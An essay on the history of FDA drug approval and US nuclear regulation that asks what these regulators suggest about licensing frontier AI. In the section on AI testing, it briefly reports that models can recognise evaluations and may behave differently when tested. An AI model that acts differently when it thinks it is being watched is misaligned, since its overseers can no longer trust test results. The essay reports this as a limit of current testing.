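Thalidomide was unsafe, but the main new duty Congress imposed on drug companies in 1962 was to prove that their drugs worked. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating high prices and worthless medicines, and the scandal rescued his weakened bill. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" of efficacy from adequate and well-controlled investigations. The FDA got 180 days to review each application, and a drug could no longer go on sale simply because the agency had not objected in time. Researchers had to get patients'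 informed consent for experiments, with some exceptions, and companies had to report side effects. The agency also re-examined the drugs it had allowed since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

### How a drug gets approved

The agency's control now begins well before sale:

1. The company tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals, then tells the FDA how it plans to test it in people. The agency has 30 days to stop the trial.
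2. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose.
3. In phase 2, they look for signs of benefit and common side effects in up to a few hundred patients.
4. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The company and the agency normally agree beforehand on the endpoint, the outcome that will count as success.
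5. The company submits all its results. The agency's doctors and statisticians check the analysis, often from the data on individual patients, and inspectors may visit the factory and the trial sites.
6. The agency approves the drug for stated uses, or sends a letter explaining what is missing.

Requiring approval before sale gives a company a reason to look for harm, because it can't earn anything from the product until it has. After the product is on the market, looking for harm can lose the company money. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024) cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The FDA's position is weaker once a drug is on sale. It can demand new warnings or further studies and can withdraw its approval, but it relies heavily on voluntary reports of side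 effects, and the company has revenue to defend.

Drug companies still pay for most of the trials, just as the lead industry paid for Robert Kehoe's laboratory. But Kehoe chose his own questions and kept his own data, while sales continued. Before it can sell a drug, a company has to persuade a regulator who helped to choose the question and can reanalyse the data.

### Reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter attributes the FDA's strength to its reputation. Congress, doctors, scientists, companies and patients all judge whether the agency is competent, honest and protective, and Kelsey's refusal became the best-known evidence that it was. A company that expects reviewers to catch a weak trial will usually run a better one without being ordered to, and legislators will trust an agency with this reputation with wide powers. Carpenter also stresses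 the FDA's less obvious influence on how scientists think. Scientists around the world now plan research in phases and use the term "efficacy" as the agency's rules define it.

Carpenter's theory is partly a reply to the theory of regulatory capture. If officials sometimes favour large, familiar companies, they may be trying to protect the agency's reputation by dealing with firms whose work they know, rather than to help the industry. The two explanations can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, but Carpenter's also explains why officials are so cautious, since a harmful drug that the agency approved does lasting damage to its reputation.

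### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by delaying a good one. Suppose 100 new drugs are awaiting a decision. Ninety are good, and each would save 200 lives a year. The other ten do no good, and each would kill 1,000 people before doctors noticed. Another year of trials would expose eight of the ten bad drugs.

The extra year prevents 8 × 1,000 = 8,000 deaths from bad drugs, but 90 × 200 = 18,000 patients die waiting for the good ones, a net loss of 10,000 lives. If the good drugs were only slightly better than existing treatments and each saved 50 lives a year, 4,500 patients would die waiting, and the extra year would save a net 3,500 lives. The gains and losses are equal when each good drug saves about 89 lives a year. The same trial requirement can therefore be too strict for the first treatment for a disease and too lax for the tenth drug for high blood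 pressure.

The victims of the two errors aren't equally visible. The families of the 8,000 would know which drug to blame, but hardly anyone would connect the deaths of the 18,000 from their diseases with the agency's decision. An official who cares about the agency's reputation, or her own, therefore has good reason to ask for another trial.

In the early 1970s critics tried to measure the harm done by this caution. The pharmacologist William Wardell found that since 1962 Britain had introduced more new drugs than the United States, often sooner, and called the difference the "drug lag". In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs a year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and that patients had lost more from this decline than they had gained from keeping useless drugs off the market.

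Their critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962 and fell in other countries too, and that many of the missing drugs were minor variations on old ones. Peltzman also inferred a drug's value from its sales, which assumes that doctors soon learn what works. Javorsky cites an estimate that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, halving every nine or ten years. This partly supports the critics, because the decline lasted too long to blame on a single statute.

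Individual drugs can support either side. Britons with angina could take propranolol, a beta blocker, years before the FDA approved it for that use. They could also take practolol, a related drug that the agency never approved, until doctors found that it damaged patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen. The lag was real, and Wardell's comparison is hard to explain away, but nobody has established how much of the lag the 1962 law caused or what net effect the lag had on deaths.

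### AIDS and accelerated approval

AIDS made the victims of delay visible. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters organised by the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 180. The protesters had read the trial protocols and demanded specific changes, including access to experimental drugs for people who couldn't join a trial and an end to placebo trials for the dying. Later that month the agency issued rules, already in preparation, to speed up the testing of drugs for life-threatening diseases.

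In 1992 the FDA added accelerated approval. For a serious disease without good treatments, a company can rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. For HIV drugs this was the number of certain immune cells, which changes within months, whereas survival takes years to measure. The company must then run further trials to confirm that patients benefit, and the agency can withdraw the drug if they don't.

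Patients had changed the rules by showing officials what delay meant for them, like the shoe-wearer in Dewey's comparison. But patients did not all want the same thing. In 1994 some activists who had fought for speed opposed accelerated approval for saquinavir, a new HIV drug, because they feared nobody would ever find out how well it worked.

Their worry was reasonable. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, yet Makena stayed on the market until 2023. At the end of 2022 Congress gave the agency the power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

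### Fees and deadlines

The agency was also slow because it was short of reviewers. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay fees for reviews, and in return the FDA promised to meet deadlines. Since 1997 it has aimed to decide most standard applications within ten months and priority ones within six. The average time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

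In 2008, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn used approvals from 1950 to 2004 to test whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe, as Harvard Magazine described in *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Once the deadlines were in place, approvals clustered in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times.

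Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA officials disputed how the researchers had classified some of the drugs. Difficult drugs may also both take longer to review and cause more trouble later. Carpenter and other colleagues found the pattern again in 2012. It is good evidence against rigid deadlines, but it doesn't show that the faster reviews did more harm than good overall.

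The AI Now Institute objects that the fees make the agency account for its budget to the companies it reviews, which gives them leverage. Without that money, the agency might have gone back to 33-month reviews, so critics of the fees need to argue for a larger appropriation from Congress instead.

### The outside advisers

Before a difficult decision, the FDA can put questions to an advisory committee, which normally votes in public. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings between 2008 and 2015. It found that the agency went against the vote 22 per cent of the time, and did so more often when the committee was divided. In three-quarters of the disagreements, the agency was stricter than its advisers.

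Advisory committees vote in favour far more often than against, so the FDA has more chances to be stricter than they are. According to figures in MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the agency took a stricter line after 23 per cent of favourable votes and a more lenient one after 19 per cent of the others. It was about equally ready to overrule committees in either direction, so the larger number of stricter decisions does not show that the agency is more cautious than its experts.

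Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 drug meetings from 2010 to 2021 and followed the decisions for longer. The agency's actions matched 88 per cent of the votes. It eventually approved 97 per cent of the new drugs that committees had supported and a third of those they had opposed. It often approved the opposed drugs years later, usually without asking the committee about the new evidence. The agency also consulted committees less often, holding 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021.

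High agreement does not prove that the advisers influence the agency. They may have anticipated its decision, or the agency may have chosen advisers who would agree with it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half the voters in that period were temporary members, which gave the agency room to choose. The agency's decision matched the majority vote of the temporary members in 87.5 per cent of meetings and that of the permanent members in 80.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

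Many of the best specialists have also worked for drug companies. Zhang and colleagues found no link between advisers' conflicts of interest and disagreement with the agency, but this leaves open whether the conflicts affect how advisers vote. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, while those who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. A rule against all industry ties would therefore exclude some useful experts for little gain.

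The agency's most damaging break with its advisers concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two identical trials in 2019 because the drug seemed to be failing. A reanalysis with later data showed a small slowing of decline at the high dose in one trial and none in the other. In November 2020 the agency asked its committee whether the better trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

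The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 anyway, through accelerated approval, because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. The agency had not asked the committee whether amyloid was a good enough surrogate. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote Daval and colleagues' study. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024. The advisers could not stop the approval, but their public vote gave the insurer and the press reason to doubt it.

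### The agency since 2025

Carpenter's theory implies that the FDA could lose power without any change in the law, and the past two years have tested this. In the spring of 2025, the health department under Robert F. Kennedy Jr. set out to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. The department said it would spare drug reviewers, but many experienced people left. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies in November 2026. Richard Pazdur, the FDA's former head of cancer drugs, said in June that the agency was at a critical juncture (Vinluan, *Former FDA Officials*, 2026).

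The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned in May 2026. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, then announced that he was leaving, and on 30 November Kennedy named Sara Brenner as the next acting head. The White House had just withdrawn a nominee for the permanent post. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect no other nominee for the rest of President Trump's term.

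Makary had announced some policies in journal articles, which gave the public no formal chance to comment. Diamantas retreated from them, as RAPS reported in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. How well a public advisory committee can check the agency depends on the people who appoint it. In July one such panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides popular with Kennedy's supporters, despite little evidence that they were safe or effective, as Fidler reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (2026). The agency's own staff had raised concerns about conflicts of interest beforehand, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

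### An "FDA for AI"

Andrew Tutt, then a government lawyer, proposed in 2017 that an agency modelled on the FDA should approve certain complex algorithms before sale. He argued that buyers can't judge such products, that harm is hard to trace to whoever is responsible, and that a failure in a car or a power grid could kill people. Under his proposal, most algorithms would need only standards or disclosure, or no oversight at all. Tutt wanted Congress to act before a disaster this time.

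*Certified Safe* extends the idea to frontier models. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The regulator and developer would then agree on safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. Controls would begin before training because a company can use a finished model internally, and thieves can steal it, before any sale. The FDA's power to stop human trials is the nearest equivalent in drug law.

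The AI Now Institute, which is critical of the large technology companies, does not endorse a new agency. It thinks approval suits particular applications, such as a system for reading X-rays, better than the general-purpose models they are built on, because nobody can list every use of a general model and test whether it is safe and effective for each. It most values the lesson that control of market entry forces companies to produce information. It also wants evidence of benefits, because regulators can't weigh risks against benefits that are only promised.

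Carpenter himself doubted the analogy. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell gave four reasons why approval, applied simplistically, would fit frontier models badly:

- It is hard to say what the product is. A pill stays the same, whereas developers update a model and customers connect it to other software.
- The harms are deeply uncertain. A drug trial estimates the rate of outcomes that doctors can name in advance.
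- Risks can spread. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, but a model can harm people who never used it, and its files can be copied.
- Many parties share the work. One company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it.

They did not reject approval altogether, and thought that better testing and experience with other rules could overcome some of these problems.

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson object to licensing on principle. In the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*, they argue that AI touches every industry, so an agency overseeing all of it would need expertise in everything and would become a "shadow legislator". They expect established companies to use the rules against smaller rivals. They also argue that developers update systems weekly or even daily, too fast for formal approval, and that audits depend on value judgements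 about privacy, accuracy and safety.

Drug regulation supports their warning about competition. Javorsky, who favours an FDA for AI, concedes that the cost of approval makes many small drug companies depend on large ones. The objection about expertise is weaker against a narrow agency for frontier models that would leave cars and medical devices to their existing regulators.

### What AI testing has and hasn't solved

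Current testing partly answers several of these objections. Developers and government institutes now test models for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. These tests don't require a list of every use, which reduces the difficulty the AI Now Institute raised. They also take days or weeks, while a drug trial takes years, so a regulator could repeat them for major updates, though not for daily ones.

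Governments have also acquired some of the necessary expertise. Javorsky complained in 2024 that Google DeepMind was the only major developer to have let Britain's AI Safety Institute evaluate its technology. By the end of that year, British and American government testers had examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release.

Tests of AI models still leave deep uncertainty. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but a clean result may only mean that the testers missed something, and they can't test for harms that nobody has imagined. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that drug regulators never face. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance. The tests have also done little to measure benefits.

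Defining the product is also still difficult. In July 2026 the White House was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for evaluating advanced models before release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that it was still unclear what would count as a frontier model, how the review would work and whether the scheme was really voluntary. A developer that can decline a test has less reason to produce evidence than a drug company that needs evidence to sell its product.

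Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026, according to Shibu's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). The Trump administration had already rejected one. In July, its departing adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "There will not be an FDA for AI," arguing that an agency that made developers hire lawyers before each release would slow progress. Yet only weeks earlier, even without an approval agency, the government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused the launch of an OpenAI model, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). A drug company at least knows in advance what kind of evidence the FDA wants, and if the agency turns it down, the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

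## Nuclear power and an agency that both promoted and regulated

For twenty years, Congress made one agency responsible both for building up the nuclear power industry and for deciding whether its reactors were safe. Congress never gave the FDA a comparable duty to help companies sell more medicines.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose five members the president appointed, took over the American nuclear weapons programme in 1947. The law then kept nuclear technology in government hands, but in 1954 Congress opened it to private companies. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mostly to fear that the Soviet Union or Britain would get ahead in civilian reactors. The new Act made the AEC responsible for encouraging the industry, protecting the public from its radiation, and making nuclear weapons.

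Utilities were in no hurry to build reactors, because coal was cheaper and an accident could ruin them. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, kept pressing for results. AEC commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

Plant designs differed too much for a fixed rulebook, so the AEC judged each plant separately, in two steps. It issued a construction permit if there was "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run safely, and an operating licence once the company had built the plant and settled the remaining questions. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, reviewed each application, but the commissioners decided whether to approve it.

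### The Fermi permit

In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type that produces more fuel than it uses. Engineers knew much less about breeders than about water-cooled reactors, and a small experimental one in Idaho had partly melted weeks earlier. The advisory committee concluded that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site "without public hazard".

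In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency was still considering the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisers' doubts. The AEC offered the Joint Committee the advisers' report only if it stayed confidential, and refused to give it to the governor of Michigan. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

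The Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. The majority had a reasonable argument, since the permit was marked "conditional" and allowed the company to build the reactor but not to run it. But refusing a licence becomes much harder once a company has spent millions on the plant. Justice William Douglas dissented, calling the procedure "a light-hearted approach" to a deadly technology. In October 1966 a piece of metal came loose from a liner that the designers had added late as a safety measure. It blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

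Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, had his staff consider splitting the AEC in two. They advised against it because they doubted that enough qualified people would take purely regulatory jobs. Anderson settled for three reforms that would give the advisory committee a basis in statute, make its reports on licence applications public, and require a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three, so he attached them to a bill it badly wanted.

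That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private insurers would cover a reactor for at most 60 million dollars, and the Act added 500 million dollars of government coverage. The commissioners could still grant a permit against their advisers' judgement, but they could no longer do so in secret.

### WASH-740 and its update

Before Congress voted on the insurance, the Joint Committee asked how bad an accident could be. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory answered in *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), an Atomic Energy Commission report usually known as WASH-740. In their worst case, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in damage. Their estimate of the yearly chance of a major accident was so wide that it amounted to a guess, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per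 reactor.

In 1964, with the insurance law due for renewal, Representative Chet Holifield casually asked the AEC to update the study. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, used the agency's files to reconstruct what followed. Reactors had grown several times larger, and Brookhaven's new worst case assumed that every safeguard failed. One early estimate was 45,000 deaths. The scientists then left out casualties because the numbers were very uncertain and sure to cause alarm, but still projected $17 billion in damage and contamination of an area that could be as large as Pennsylvania.

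Officials hoped that a low probability of catastrophe would make these figures less frightening, and they hired the Planning Research Corporation to estimate it. Using data from 1,500 reactor-years of American experience (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), the company concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no more than one in 500 per reactor-year.

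That figure follows from the absence of any catastrophe so far. If a reactor's yearly chance of catastrophe is p, the chance of 1,500 reactor-years without one is about e^(−1,500p). At p = 1/500 this is e^(−3), or 5 per cent, and at higher rates it is lower still. So one in 500 was the highest rate consistent with the record at that 5 per cent threshold. The real rate could have been far lower, but showing in this way that it was below one in a million would have taken 3 million reactor-years without a catastrophe.

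The AEC could not easily use an alarming study or a reassuring one. If a catastrophe was credible, it was hard to justify building reactors near cities, as utilities wanted to do, and if it was not, the industry did not need the government's insurance. John Palfrey, a commissioner who wanted to publish the study, told his colleagues that they were treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too big for the companies to bear.

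Clifford Beck, the official in charge, had meanwhile shown the drafts to a committee of the nuclear industry's trade association, which urged the AEC to keep them from the public. In June 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who had chaired the AEC since 1961, told the Joint Committee in a two-page letter that the damage could be "substantially more" than estimated in 1957, but he gave no figures. When David Pesonen, a Californian campaigner against a proposed reactor, asked for the update, Palfrey himself replied that no new report existed. The AEC released the drafts in 1973, after a lawyer for its critics threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

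Walker thinks scientists lost little by this, because the update contained no important discovery about reactor safety. He also thinks the AEC had good reason to fear misuse of the figures, but he still calls the decision "inept as well as ill-advised". That judgement seems right, because the companies had read drafts that the people living near the reactors had not.

### Emergency cooling and the split

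Utilities ordered 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent. The new reactors were so large that the containment building, the last barrier against a radioactive release, might not hold if the fuel melted. Safety therefore depended on the emergency core cooling system, which floods the fuel with water if a pipe breaks. The AEC had tested this system very little, and it was moving money from the tests to its favourite project, the breeder reactor.

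In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core. About 90 per cent of the water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model was crude, nine inches long compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, but nobody had predicted the result. The AEC tried to keep the result from the public and even from the Joint Committee, and in June 1971 it hurriedly issued interim rules.

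The Union of Concerned Scientists, a new group of critics, attacked the rules as vague. Hearings began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. Experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they too had doubts. Alvin Weinberg, whose Oak Ridge laboratory employed several of them, told the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations nobody had checked against full-scale experiments. By Weinberg's account, Holifield told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. The AEC pushed Weinberg out in 1973.

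The final rule was somewhat stricter than the interim one, lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. Larger tests finally began in Idaho in late 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the licensing calculations had predicted. So the AEC was probably right that the systems would work, but in 1971 it lacked the evidence to say so, and it had treated the people who pointed this out as a nuisance.

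By 1974 both sides wanted to break up the agency. Critics said that the fox was guarding the henhouse, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted an agency that would license plants faster. Congress gave the AEC's research and promotion to a body that soon became part of the Department of Energy. Regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent commission that opened in January 1975. Most of the AEC's regulatory staff moved across, along with its rules and its habits. (The same conflict arises over AI offices placed in departments that promote industry.)

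### Fault trees and the Rasmussen report

The AEC had never found a convincing way to estimate the likelihood of a meltdown. In 1972 it asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again. His team of 60 spent three years and about $4 million on what became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, breaks a rare disaster down into more common failures whose rates engineers can estimate, then combines those estimates.

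An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backward to every combination of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it.

An emergency cooling system might have two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If a large pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown by this path is one in 100 million per reactor-year. But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, the system fails about once in 1,000 attempts, and a meltdown by this path becomes roughly ten times as likely.

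Shared causes of this kind are easy to miss. In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation on electrical cables. The fire burned for seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including systems meant to back each other up.

Rasmussen's team added up all the paths to a core melt they could find and estimated the chance of one at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. They expected most melts to hurt few people, because the containment would hold for a while and much of the radioactivity would settle inside it. The summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with other dangers and put it roughly level with the risk from meteors. Its charts of deaths left out the cancers that would appear years later. The team left it to a "broader segment of society" to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

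The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review Rasmussen's study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. Rasmussen's summary gave its accident probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five either way, but the group thought the study's error bounds were in general greatly understated. According to the NRC's account of the review, the group also found that the study's staff had evaded some cogent criticisms. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that Rasmussen's findings might be right, but that nobody could measure whether they were.

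Some engineers thought the estimate was far too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average figure was most likely 12 times too high, though it agreed that the error bars were much too narrow. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the summary.

### What one meltdown can show

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out. The instruments did not make the leak clear. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the operators reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held. Less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor, and later studies found no rise in cancer nearby that they could attribute to the accident.

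Rasmussen's team had counted about 200 reactor-years of American commercial operation by 1975. Some 60 plants running for another three and a half years brought the total to roughly 400. At Rasmussen's rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number of core melts is 400/20,000 = 0.02, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2 per cent. At the upper end of the study's range, one in 4,000, the chance is nearly 10 per cent. If the rate was one-twelfth of Rasmussen's, as Science Applications claimed, the chance was about one in 600.

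The accident was therefore a surprise on Rasmussen's central estimate, and a much bigger one for anyone who thought that estimate too pessimistic. But one melt in 400 reactor-years is compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a true rate anywhere from about one in 70 to one in 16,000 reactor-years. Stopping the count on the day of the accident also makes the rate look as high as possible. American plants have since run well over 4,000 reactor-years without another melt, and a rate of one in 20,000 would give about a one in five chance of at least one melt over the whole period. That later record can't show what the risk was in 1979, though, because the industry changed its plants and training after the accident.

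Rasmussen's method held up better than his estimate of the risk. His team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks the AEC had concentrated on. After 1979 the NRC used the method more, mostly to find weak points in a plant rather than to prove the plant safe.

### The Kemeny Commission and the industry's own inspectors

President Carter appointed twelve people to investigate the accident at Three Mile Island, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Only a few were nuclear specialists. The others included a state governor, a trade union leader and a woman who lived near the plant. They reported in October 1979 that the main problem was people. Managers and regulators had come to believe that the plants were safe enough, and had paid little attention to training or to earlier incidents. In September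 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency cooling. They realised their mistake in time, but nobody warned the crew at Three Mile Island.

The Kemeny Commission thought that the NRC still had some of the AEC's promotional outlook four years after the split. It proposed replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator whom the president could dismiss, an arrangement closer to Wilson's views than to Landis's. Carter kept the five-member commission but gave its chairman more power. Kemeny's group also warned that companies could come to treat compliance with a mass of detailed rules as equivalent to safety, and told the industry to set and enforce higher standards of its own.

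In December 1979 the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta, with a retired admiral from the nuclear navy as its first president. About every two years, a team of inspectors, some borrowed from other utilities, spends a couple of weeks at each plant and grades it. The institute also collects reports of faults and sends the lessons to every plant, so that a fault like the one at Davis-Besse would not go unnoticed again.

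INPO has no legal power to punish anyone. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees found that its force came from the utilities' dependence on one another, since a meltdown at the worst plant could close even the best one. Changes to the Price-Anderson Act also require each owner to help pay for a serious accident at any other owner's reactor, with a current maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the utilities' chief executives one another's grades. The mutual company that insures the plants requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums.

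Peer pressure from INPO worked at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, only after the government had closed it. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after finding that control-room operators slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the utility's board blaming its top managers, and within months the utility's chairman and president had left.

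*AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) ranked American agencies on features that might matter for regulating AI. The NRC was in the 98th percentile overall but only the 48th for enforcement against powerful companies. However, the paper measured enforcement by fines, which a regulator needs less if it can shut down a reactor.

Plants improved over this period. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the NRC also tightened its rules during those years. INPO's inspection reports are secret, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a citizens' group. Secrecy probably makes plant staff franker with inspectors, but it means the public has to rely on the industry's own account of the results.

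Neither the split nor the institute prevented a near miss at Davis-Besse in 2002. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold in the cooling water. NRC staff had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let the owner wait until February. The NRC had no duty to promote the industry, yet its inspector general found that a wish to spare the company expense had played a large part in the decision.

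### Did regulation make reactors too expensive?

Others think the NRC was too strict. Bernard Cohen, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that regulators had quadrupled the price of a plant by repeatedly tightening requirements. By his figures, new rules in the 1970s increased the steel in a plant by 41 per cent and the concrete by 27 per cent. Changes during construction raised costs the most, since builders had to tear out finished work while paying interest on their loans. Utilities ordered no new plants for decades after 1978.

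Construction records partly support him. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident cost far more than those completed earlier. But orders had collapsed before the accident, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. The low prices of the 1960s were also partly artificial, because General Electric and Westinghouse had sold complete plants at fixed prices to create a market. Walker and Wellock put the companies' losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

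In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the construction costs by item. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as engineering and supervising the work. Safety rules affect these too, so regulation may still have contributed, but the researchers also found that workers on recent projects got far less done per hour than the industry had expected. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, which started up in 2023 and 2024, were built under a combined licence designed to prevent late changes. They still finished seven years late and cost about 35 billion dollars, more than twice the original estimate.

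South Korea lowered its reactor costs under a safety regulator by repeatedly building similar designs. But in 2012 investigators there found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts. On this evidence, unstable rules made American reactors considerably more expensive, but loosening the rules would not have been enough to make them cheap.

Utilities that cancelled reactors often burned coal instead. Deaths from coal smoke are as hard to trace to a regulator's caution as deaths from a delay in approving a drug. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide. Under its founding statute, the NRC had no reason to count such deaths.

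### The regulator under pressure again

Congress took up this complaint in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act lowered fees for companies developing new kinds of reactor. It also required the NRC to add to its mission statement that it would work efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. This was a step back towards the AEC's duty to promote the industry, though well short of it.

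President Trump's executive order of 23 May 2025 went much further. It set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050 and told the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. By 1970 the overloaded AEC was taking about that long over a construction permit alone. The order also told the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026, and it cut the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the statutory minimum. The committee's doubts about the Fermi reactor had earlier led Congress to protect the committee. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a cause. The president's power to do this was at issue in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

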